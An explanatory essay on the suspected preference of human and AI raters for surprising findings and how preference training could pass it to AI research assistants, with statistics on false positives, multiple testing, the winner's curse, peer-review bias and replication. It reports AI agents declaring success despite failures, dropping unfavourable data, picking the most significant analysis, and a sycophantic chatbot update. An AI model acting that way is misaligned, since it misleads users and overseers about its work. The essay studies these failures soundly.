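# Rater preference for surprising findings in the training of AI research assistants

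## Preference training and the suspected bias

AI research assistants are systems that search the literature, analyse data, run experiments or write up findings. Developers train them partly through preference training. A rater (a person or another AI model) picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and the system is then trained to make outputs like the chosen one more likely. If raters tend to prefer surprising findings, the model could learn the same preference. It might then overstate its results, keep analysing until something striking turns up, or leave out the analyses that found nothing. This is still a suspicion, because no known experiment has isolated a preference for surprise among raters and traced it through training into finished reports. The case for it rests on evidence about its separate parts.

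### One dataset, two reports

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, asked AI analysts to use data from a long-running American election survey to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their declared ideology more closely. An assistant could write two very different reports on this question without including a false number in either. In a modest report, it would write that the estimated effect is close to zero, that its sign changes with how one pools the election years, and that the data do not settle the question. In a striking report, it would write that television news pulls voters away from their own ideology, and it would present a single analysis with a small p-value.

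The two reports are made up, but the variation they illustrate is real. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them for faulty methods or invented results. Among the analyses that passed, estimates on the television question still ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and the regression method. Human analysts differ in the same way. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 teams found a significant effect while 9 did not. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data. On one question about trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares accounted for 95% of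 the variance in the answers. An assistant can often reach several defensible results, and someone or something has to choose which one to write up.

Now suppose the rater prefers the striking report, which gives a clear answer where the other is tentative. The rater cannot see any analyses that the assistant ran and dropped. One such choice barely changes the model, but thousands of them teach it that raters prefer confident reports of unexpected findings. The stored data record only which report won, so they don't show whether the rater liked the clear prose or the startling claim.

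### How preference training works

A program can check a formal proof or run the tests on a piece of code, but open-ended research reports "lack exact answer verifiers" (*RubricEM*, 2026). A report can also fail on several separate criteria. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations, the handling of contradictions and the calibration of uncertainty, among others. Developers therefore rely on judgments of a report's quality.

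The method is older than research assistants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, in three steps that remain the standard pattern:

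1. The developers collect several outputs for the same request, from the current model and from other sources, and raters pick the better of each pair. Stiennon's team gathered 64,832 such comparisons.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads an output and returns a single number. They adjust it until chosen outputs tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
3. The model in training, called the policy, writes new outputs. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score well. The cycle can then start again with fresh comparisons.

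The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that output A beats output B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A and B equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Christiano's team compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimise the average of −log *P* over all the raters' choices, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made. For a single pair, −log *P* is 0.31 if the model puts the winner one point ahead and 1.31 if it puts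 the winner one point behind.

Preference training can favor surprising reports over better-supported ones even when raters value support. Suppose raters choose the more surprising of two equally well-supported reports 65% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Suppose they also choose the better-supported of two equally surprising reports 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. If the two effects add, a surprising but weakly supported report scores 0.21 higher than an unsurprising but well-supported one, because the raters value surprise slightly more than support.

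Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of an output's features, fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. Any feature that regularly goes with winning can therefore gain weight, whether or not it should count. They also point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a reward model trained on pairs cannot learn from them that both reports were too weak to publish.

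Careless rating is less of a concern than a bias that most raters share. Christiano's team allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors largely cancel out, but a shared preference is indistinguishable from quality in the data. Stiennon's team knew of an earlier project whose summaries pleased the hired raters but disappointed the researchers. They trained their own raters closely, until the raters agreed with researchers in 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Such supervision can counter preferences that the researchers do not have, but it would do little about a preference for surprising findings if the researchers had it too.

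In the third step developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty. The training objective becomes

$$\text{average reward} - \tau \cdot D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term measures how far the policy π has drifted from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage, and τ sets the price of drifting. The penalty slows movement in every direction, good or bad. There are shortcuts, too: direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, and AI raters can stand in for people. In all these versions the choices between outputs still decide what training reinforces.

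Developers have begun to apply preference training to research itself. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained small models to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher. Two doctoral students rated each idea by how much they liked it. Three AI raters separately scored qualities including novelty, plausibility and excitement, and the sum of these scores served as the overall judgment, so ten extra points of excitement could make up for ten lost points of plausibility. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of raters, treating the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs as the preferred one. Both projects deal with untested ideas rather than findings. For whole reports, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, took part of their reference ranking from a scheme that scores comprehensiveness,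 insight, instruction-following and readability. The scheme has no separate score for how well the evidence supports a report's claims, so a reward model that matched such a ranking perfectly could still judge that support poorly.

### Surprise, novelty, interest and support

A surprising claim is one that the reader thought improbable before seeing the evidence, so the same claim may surprise a specialist but not a newcomer. Formal measures often use a different definition. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) describes "Bayesian surprise" as the size of the change in an agent's beliefs, and *AutoDiscovery* (2025) guides an automated search for findings by rewarding the shift in average belief from before the evidence to after it. The two definitions can give different results when the evidence is weak. A reader who gave the television claim a 10% chance might move to 60% after strong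 evidence. After one fragile analysis, a careful reader might move only to 12%, while a hasty reader would still move to 60%. The claim was equally improbable beforehand in each case, but the careful reader learned almost nothing from the fragile analysis.

Novelty is difference from earlier work. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, complain that many researchers use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, although the words mean very different things. *Novelty is not surprise*, on human decision-making, says that novelty depends on how rarely something has occurred, and surprise on how far it departs from what a person expects given their picture of the world. The first survey of news habits in a small country is novel even if it finds the pattern that everyone expected.

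Interest is the rater's judgment that a finding deserves attention, for whatever reason. Findings are often interesting because they are surprising. Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, reviewed a number of famous social theories and concluded that the interesting ones contradict some assumption of their audience. But an unsurprising finding can also be interesting, as a routine confirmation that a common drug is safe will be to anyone who takes it.

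Support is how far the evidence presented justifies the claim as worded, so it can change with the wording even when the numbers stay the same. For example, the same results may support "in one of several analyses, heavy viewers' opinions fitted their ideology less closely" well, but not "television news pulls voters away from their ideology".

It is reasonable for raters to give some credit for surprise, because a research assistant that only confirmed what everyone expected would be accurate but nearly useless. In information theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so for a reader who is 95% sure of something, confirmation carries 0.07 bits and refutation 4.3. But a refutation has this value only if it is true. Suppose a striking claim would be worth five units to a field if true and has a 20% chance of being true, while a modest claim would be worth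 two and has a 90% chance. Their expected values are 1.0 and 1.8, before subtracting any harm from following a false lead. A rater who considers only what each claim would be worth if true will wrongly pick the striking one. The suspected bias is this overvaluing of striking claims, and raters could show it without any liking for falsehood.

### Three kinds of harm

Sensational wording makes a claim sound more dramatic without changing its content, as when an assistant calls a small difference "a startling reversal". Overclaiming changes the content, because the assistant states more than the evidence, or the work it did, can justify. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports this problem from four attempts to have language models produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. The agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, and Trehan and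 Chopra had to tone down overoptimistic claims in the paper from the successful attempt. A spurious result is a more basic problem, because the pattern itself comes from chance, error or selective analysis.

A check that catches one of these can miss the others. Gu and her co-authors had a separate model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model saw it, to reduce the effect of wording. They also penalised ideas that presented expected outcomes as established results, which is one sort of overclaiming. Neither measure would stop a spurious result if applied to finished reports, because an assistant can describe a chance pattern in neutral language and report its p-value accurately. Somebody has to see the analyses that the assistant discarded, or collect new data, to find the fault.

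### The hypothesis in four links

For a taste for surprise among raters to corrupt research assistants, four things have to be true together:

1. Raters favour surprising findings by more than those findings are worth.
2. Surprising claims are true less often than unsurprising ones with similar-looking evidence.
3. Training passes the raters' taste on to the model and amplifies it.
4. The model satisfies that taste by means other than better discoveries, such as bolder wording or a choice among many analyses.

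The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If raters rewarded surprising findings only as much as they deserved, they would be teaching the model something useful. And if true discovery were the only way to get a high score, even a badly biased rater would get good science out of the model.

Training can pass people's preferences on to a model, though the best-known case concerns flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made the model noticeably too eager to please, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the signal probably amplified the flattery. The company had changed several things at once, so the case is suggestive but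 not a clean test. Gao and Xiao found that high ratings influenced agents even without training. Written peer review left the disagreement among their 150 agents almost unchanged, but when the agents read the five top-rated reports, their estimates converged, largely because they imitated what they had read.

Bertran's team varied the instructions to their analysts, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for a supporting result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the most aggressive instructions and 23% under neutral ones, but the instructions still shifted conclusions among the runs that passed. Because the pressure came from a prompt and pushed towards confirmation, the experiment does not show how a trained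 preference for surprising findings would affect a model. It does show that a model can shift its conclusions substantially towards a desired result through analyses that an auditor accepts.

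## Why selecting surprising results selects more false ones

The second part of the hypothesis is that surprising claims are true less often than unsurprising ones with similar-looking evidence. Most of this follows from probability theory if readers' expectations are roughly right.

### The chance that a positive result is true

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it reports an effect when there is none. Researchers usually hold the false-positive rate at 5% by calling a result "significant" only when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. The chance that a significant result is true depends on power, the false-positive rate, and the prior, which is the probability before the study that the effect is real.

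Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined the three quantities. He expressed the prior as odds. With the prior as a probability, his formula becomes

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\text{prior} \times \text{power}}{\text{prior} \times \text{power} + (1 - \text{prior}) \times \alpha}$$

where α is the false-positive rate. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If half the hypotheses are true, the 500 true ones produce 400 positive results and the 500 false ones produce 25, so 94% of the positives are true. If only 50 of the hypotheses are true, they produce 40 positives while the 950 false ones produce about 47, and only 46% of the positives are true. The methods and the threshold are the same in both cases, and a reader comparing two of the papers might see no difference in quality.

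A surprising claim is one the reader thought unlikely, so if the reader's expectations are reasonably accurate, it is more likely to be false than an unsurprising one. But a newcomer may be astonished by an established fact only because they don't know the field, and their astonishment is no evidence against it. A rater's surprise is therefore a warning sign only to the extent that the rater knows the field.

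At 80% power, a positive result is more likely true than false once the prior exceeds about 6%. The threshold is higher for weaker studies. With 20% power and a 5% prior, only 17% of positive results are true. Ioannidis gave a more extreme example, a search with 60% power through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. A variant that just reaches significance is twelve times as likely to be a real cause as it was before the test, but the chance is still only about 1 in 800.

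He then added a term for bias, the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, through selective reporting or a flexible choice of methods. A bias of 10% lowers the 94% in the first example to 85% and the 46% in the second to 23%. The drop is much larger for surprising claims because many more of the hypotheses tested are false, and bias can turn these into findings.

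### Searching many analyses

One source of such bias is repeated testing. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) gives the standard calculation. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a single test of a non-existent effect has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that twenty independent tests all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. With 100 tests, it is above 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

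The table below shows how these pressures lower the chance that a reported positive is true. All figures assume 80% power and a 5% threshold. The last two columns also assume that the tests are independent and that the researcher reports a positive if any of them succeeds.

| Prior | One test | One test, 10% bias | Any of 4 tests | Any of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 84% | 61% |
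| 20% | 80% | 59% | 57% | 28% |
| 5% | 46% | 23% | 22% | 8% |

Different analyses of one dataset usually agree more than independent tests would, so rerunning the same data does less damage than the last columns suggest, though the damage can still be large. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the rate of false positives, even when researchers nominally accept a rate of no more than 5%.

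A researcher can have this problem without running all twenty tests. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe a researcher who runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear only among men, which fits a theory that men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits a theory that women respond more to context. Testing for either pattern is reasonable once the data are in. But the p-value assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, so it understates how easily chance could have produced some reportable pattern.

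Analysts' time used to limit the deliberate version of this search, but with AI assistants another comparison takes seconds. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that help staff analyse online experiments comparing versions of a product. Some users asked whether the new version did significantly better in any seven-day period, and in a number of sessions the agent itself recommended dropping unfavourable days. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents analysed data containing no real relationship. Most of their wrong "yes" answers arose because the agent either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several models and chose the most significant one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned prior beliefs to AI agents, which explored the data and then tended to choose final analyses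 that fitted those beliefs.

### The winner's curse

Selection also exaggerates the estimated size of real effects. Suppose a true effect equals the standard error, the typical size of the random error in its estimate. To count as significant, an estimate has to be at least about twice the standard error, and therefore at least about twice the true effect. The estimates that pass are on average about two and a half times the true effect, even though each study was unbiased before selection. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

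van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. They also showed that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than advertised. For clinical trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the expected exaggeration at a factor of 2.9 for a significant result from a study of median power.

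The same thing happens when people choose the best of several options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because a high estimate is partly due to luck. Picking that option may still be sensible, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that it is a mistake to believe its estimated value.

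The problem is worse when analyses differ in reliability. If two analyses estimate an effect that is really zero, and one has three times the standard error of the other, the less reliable one will show the larger effect about 80% of the time. Anyone who prefers large effects will therefore usually prefer the worse analysis.

### Choosing among honest drafts

Suppose an assistant writes four drafts in answer to one question, each using a different sample or a different defensible method and reporting its result accurately. A rater picks the most striking, much as a researcher might run four tests and publish only the best. If the estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the largest of the four will exceed the truth by about one standard error on average, and the largest of sixteen by about 1.8. If there is no effect, the chance that at least one of the four drafts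 contains a significant result is 19%, compared with 5% for a single draft.

The two kinds of selection can compound. If the assistant tried five analyses for each of four drafts and wrote up the strongest, the rater is in effect choosing the best of twenty. A rater who applied a Bonferroni correction for the four visible drafts would still face a 22% chance of a false positive, more than four times the intended rate, because the correction leaves out the sixteen analyses that never reached a draft.

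*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in a related setting. Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best scorer if it beat the current version. With 16 test items, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, so many apparent gains were luck. The loop selected for accuracy rather than surprise, but the same problem applies to choosing between drafts, because the score used to pick the winner is a poor measure of its quality. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items never used for selection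 removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Bayesian surprise and the careful rater

None of this means that a rater has to ignore surprise. The exact measure of Bayesian surprise, as in *AutoDiscovery*, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a reader's beliefs after and before the evidence:

$$S = \sum_h P(h \mid D) \, \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(h)}$$

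Here *h* ranges over the possibilities (true and false, for a simple claim), *P(h)* is the reader's belief before seeing the data *D*, and *P(h | D)* is the belief afterward. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and it is zero if the data don't change the reader's beliefs.

Suppose a claim with a 5% prior is backed by a significant result. If the result came from the only test anyone ran, a reader who updates correctly moves to 46%, a surprise of about 1 bit. If it was a success among twenty independent tests, the reader moves only to 8%, and the surprise is less than 0.01 bits. A rater who updated correctly and rewarded Bayesian surprise would therefore give the second report almost nothing. The bias comes from taking the claim at face value. A reader who does so moves to 100% and registers 4.3 bits in both cases, so weak evidence looks as informative as strong evidence.

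A reader who updates correctly also won't drift steadily towards surprising claims. Before they read a report, the average of the beliefs it might lead them to, weighted by probability, must equal their present belief. Otherwise they should have changed their mind already. A rater whose beliefs move towards the surprising claim in report after report is either unusually ill-informed or giving the evidence too much weight.

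Shrinkage is the proper way to reduce a reported effect size. If true effects in a field vary around zero about as much as the errors in the estimates do, the best guess is half the reported figure. Noisier estimates should be reduced more. Van Zwet and Cator proved that, with the right prior, the exaggeration in the shrunken estimate disappears as the selection threshold rises. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

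Shrinkage works when the competing results concern separate effects, because the unselected results then add no information about the selected one beyond what the prior already contains. But when a research assistant runs twenty analyses of one question and reports only one, the nineteen unreported results are also evidence about the answer. A rater who does not know they exist will update too far, even with careful arithmetic.

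### Are most published findings false?

Ioannidis put estimates of priors, power and bias for different kinds of research into the formula and concluded that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment on *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called the argument partly circular because the only types of study whose findings came out more than 50% likely to be true were those he had given a prior of at least 50%. They also objected that he treated all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05, and that even his smallest bias term, 10%, drastically weakened the evidence from any study.

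Ioannidis (2007) replied to Goodman and Greenland that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also defended the bias term, arguing that however large and precise a study is, its finding cannot be more than 50% likely to be true unless the bias is smaller than the prior odds. A claim with a 5% prior has odds of 1 to 19, so with 10% bias, even a study free of random error would leave it only 34% likely to be true.

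They also disagreed about whether research in crowded fields is less reliable. Goodman and Greenland argued that more studies produce more false positives in total, but don't increase the share of positive results that are false. Ioannidis replied that his calculation concerned the chance that at least one of several studies reports a positive result, and that the danger comes from competing teams that publish only their successes. He agreed that more teams bring real progress if they all share all their results. Both sides have a point, and the same reasoning applies to an assistant that runs many analyses. The extra analyses help a reader who sees them all, but showing only the best is misleading.

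Later estimates from published p-values count against Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false, at least for medicine. Jager and Leek, in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013), estimated that 14% of significant results in leading medical journals were false. Schimmack and Bartoš, in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023), instead estimated an upper limit on the false share. If 30% of all tests come out significant, at most about 12% of those positives can be false, because false hypotheses produce positives only 5% of the time. Their estimate of the limit for clinical trials was 13%, with a range of 8% to 21%. This is close to the 15% that Ioannidis's formula had predicted for good trials with a 50% prior.

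These estimates depend on assumptions about which results get published. In *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values*, Cao, Yi and Habiger (2026) found that the estimated false discovery rate for *The Lancet* rises from about 19% to 30% if p-values below 0.025 are two and a half times as likely to be published as those between 0.025 and 0.05. They cite estimates for psychology ranging from 18% to about 49%. No single figure for all of science is credible, and Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false has not held up in general.

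None of these objections changes the dependence on the prior, which follows from Bayes' theorem. Goodman and Greenland accept it and note that statisticians had made the point for decades. When power, thresholds and bias are equal, positive results are more often false for less probable claims. Stronger evidence can make up for a low prior. A claim with a 5% prior becomes 98% likely to be true if the study meets a threshold of 0.001 while keeping its 80% power. Replication can also make up for a low prior. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended the formula to several studies of the same question. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and 80% power, a claim is about 20% likely to be true if at least one of ten studies is positive, and about 90% likely if at least three are. The calculation assumes that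 the negative studies are also on record.

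## What scientific publishing rewards and how surprising results fare when repeated

Journal reviewers do much the same job as raters. They read a report of research, judge its merits and recommend accepting or rejecting it, and their choices influence what other researchers write. Researchers have run experiments on reviewers since the 1970s, while AI raters have a short history, so there is far more evidence from reviewers on whether judges overvalue surprising findings. Projects that repeat published studies test whether surprising findings are less often true than other findings.

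Publication bias, the best-known fault of scientific publishing, means that positive or striking results are more likely to be published. But a positive result may be unsurprising, as when researchers expect to find that heavy viewers of television news hold more consistent political views, and do. A null result would be surprising if every specialist had predicted a large effect. A study could also use a novel method, such as using people's phones to record what they watch, and still reach an ordinary answer. Reviewers may like one of these qualities and dislike another, so evidence that they favour positive results does not show that they favour surprising ones.

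### The same study with different results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent versions of one manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned a review. The manuscript described a made-up experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles weakens their interest once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism believed it did, and behaviourists denied it. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the results so that one group saw findings that supported behaviourism and another saw findings that contradicted it.

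On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers who saw supportive findings gave the methods an average of 4.2, and those who saw contrary findings gave the same methods 2.4. Their average recommendations were 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between accepting the paper with moderate revisions and demanding major ones or rejecting it. Reviewers who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw supportive ones. Papers with mixed results did worst, whichever side the discussion favored.

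Because of a typing error, the methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the 12 reviewers who saw supportive findings, 3 pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw contrary findings. The reviewer groups were small, but the difference suggests that reviewers look harder for faults when they dislike a result.

The supportive findings, which Mahoney called "positive", were the ones his reviewers expected. The reviewers marked down the contrary findings, which should have surprised them more. His experiment is therefore evidence of a bias against surprise, at least when the surprise contradicts a theory the reviewer holds.

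Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment in medicine, where reviewers had less of a theory to defend. They wrote two versions of a fictitious clinical trial that differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. According to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals took part. About 97% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the no-difference version. Both versions contained planted errors, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, according to the abstract quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 compared with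 7.53), although the two sections were identical. Science News' *Journal bias* covered the experiment under a headline about journals preferring novelty, but Emerson's team had varied only whether the result was positive.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, varied the result and the expectation separately. They showed 480 economists short descriptions of four studies each. One described a Texas trial that gave $8,000 to students from low-income families. In one version the money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both, so the estimates were equally precise, but only the larger one was statistically significant. The economists thought studies with null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a relative drop of about a quarter. They also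 rated the null studies about a third of a standard deviation lower in quality and importance. Journal editors and doctoral students penalized null results to a similar degree.

Some descriptions also included a forecast by experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, the penalty for a null result grew by 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4). A forecast of no effect made no significant difference. The economists apparently expected journals to penalise a null result more when it was surprising, even though an unexpected null result tells readers more than an expected one. Chopra and colleagues cite a formal argument that journals aiming to improve policy should favour surprising findings.

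Of the three experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence on surprise, but only 3.4% of the economists invited took part. The publication question was also about what a journal would do, not what the respondent would choose. The forecasts had no clear effect on the economists' own ratings of quality.

A follow-up experiment with 95 graduate students and early-career researchers suggests that error is part of the explanation. Participants rated the estimates in null studies as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than those in studies with significant results, although the precision was the same. Someone who makes this mistake may reward a larger effect in the belief that it is better evidence.

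Studies of real submissions have found weaker effects. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002), Olson and colleagues followed manuscripts submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. After adjusting for quality and other characteristics, they found that the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results as for negative ones, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, a range that includes both no bias and nearly double the odds. The magazine *Discover* reported that an experiment that placed dummy submissions in the review process of a 2015 conference also found smaller effects than most earlier experiments of its kind.

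These findings can be compatible because real authors decide what to submit, while experiments vary only the result. If authors send journals only their strongest null results, reviewers may accept those as often as positive results even while holding null results to a higher standard.

### Null results that authors never write up

Much of the selection happens before a journal reviewer sees a paper. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 survey experiments from an American programme that reviews researchers' proposals and runs the best ones on representative samples of adults. The programme records every experiment it runs, so the team could also find those that never led to a paper. Because all the proposals had passed review and met a standard for statistical power, poor design could not easily explain the missing null results.

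Researchers wrote up 96% of experiments with strong results and published 62%, but they wrote up only 35% of those with null results and published about 21%, according to *Why Null Results Rarely See the Light of Day*, Mervis's news report on a study by Franco and her co-authors. These figures imply that about 65% of the strong results that were written up got published, compared with 60% of the null ones. Franco and her co-authors also found no significant link between results and publication once a paper had been written. Nearly all of the gap arose when researchers decided whether to write.

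Their reasons show how judges can influence work they never see. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. Two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses with smaller, less representative samples. Someone who read only those two papers would not know that better studies had failed to find the effects.

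Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, examined later projects from the same programme and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but much less often than in the previous decade. The later period coincided with the open science movement, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the movement caused the change. Null results remain rare in print. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Selection against null results very likely explains part of this, because researchers would otherwise need to be extraordinarily good at choosing hypotheses.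 Some of it could also reflect good choices of hypotheses, or abstracts that mention the one significant result among several null ones.

### Do surprising findings replicate less often?

If surprising claims start with a lower chance of being true, they should fail more often when other researchers repeat the studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the best-known test. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could and specifying their analyses in advance. Of the 97 studies that originally had positive results, 35 (36%) again showed a significant effect in the same direction. The average effect was half its original size.

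The project also collected ratings of how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24. If the studies were split evenly into surprising and unsurprising ones, a correlation of that size would mean that about 24% of the surprising findings replicated, compared with about 48% of the others. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better, with correlations of −0.33 for the p-value and 0.30 for the effect size.

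The result fits the prediction but is not strong. With 97 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.42 to −0.05. The project tested a dozen other characteristics of the studies and used five measures of success. Surprising effects did worse on all five, but some of the correlations were close to 0.1. Field may also explain part of the pattern, because half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated but only a quarter of those in social psychology did, and a simple correlation does not adjust for this. In the accepted manuscript of the paper, the Open Science Collaboration wrote only of "hints" that surprise mattered, and called the effects relatively small and inconsistent. In the published version, it wrote more plainly that "Surprising effects were less reproducible".

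A failed replication does not prove the original finding false. The replications had an average power of 92%, assuming the original effect sizes were right. But published effects tend to be too large because of the winner's curse, and a study with 92% power to detect the published effect has only about 39% power if the true effect is half as large. If all the effects were real but half their published size, there would therefore be about as many successful replications as there were in the project. Surprising findings might fail more often because more of them are false, or because their published effects are more inflated.

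People can often predict which findings will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave plain descriptions of 27 well-known studies to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. Their predictions were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined four projects in which researchers forecast the results of 103 replications. Prediction markets, where researchers traded bets on the outcomes, were right in 73% of cases, and surveys of researchers in 71%.

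These results support the idea that a claim's implausibility carries information. They also show that ordinary readers' sense of plausibility is a weak guide by itself, only nine points better than a coin toss. Information about the evidence helps. A rater with no training in a field could make some use of their own doubts, but would do better with a clear account of the statistics.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) suggest in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* that reviewers accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, which could explain why journals publish so many doubtful findings even if experts can spot them. They compared citations of 80 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate received on average 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that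 fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*. The gap was about 40 a year for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, though this compares only eight failures with 13 successes. Citations did not noticeably fall after a failed replication, and only 12% of the papers that later cited a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

The explanation goes further than the data, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy measured citations after publication and did not observe reviewers lowering their standards. Interest may raise citations without having affected review. A few famous papers can also shift the average considerably in such small samples. In the psychology project, an index of importance that included citation impact correlated only weakly with replication (−0.11).

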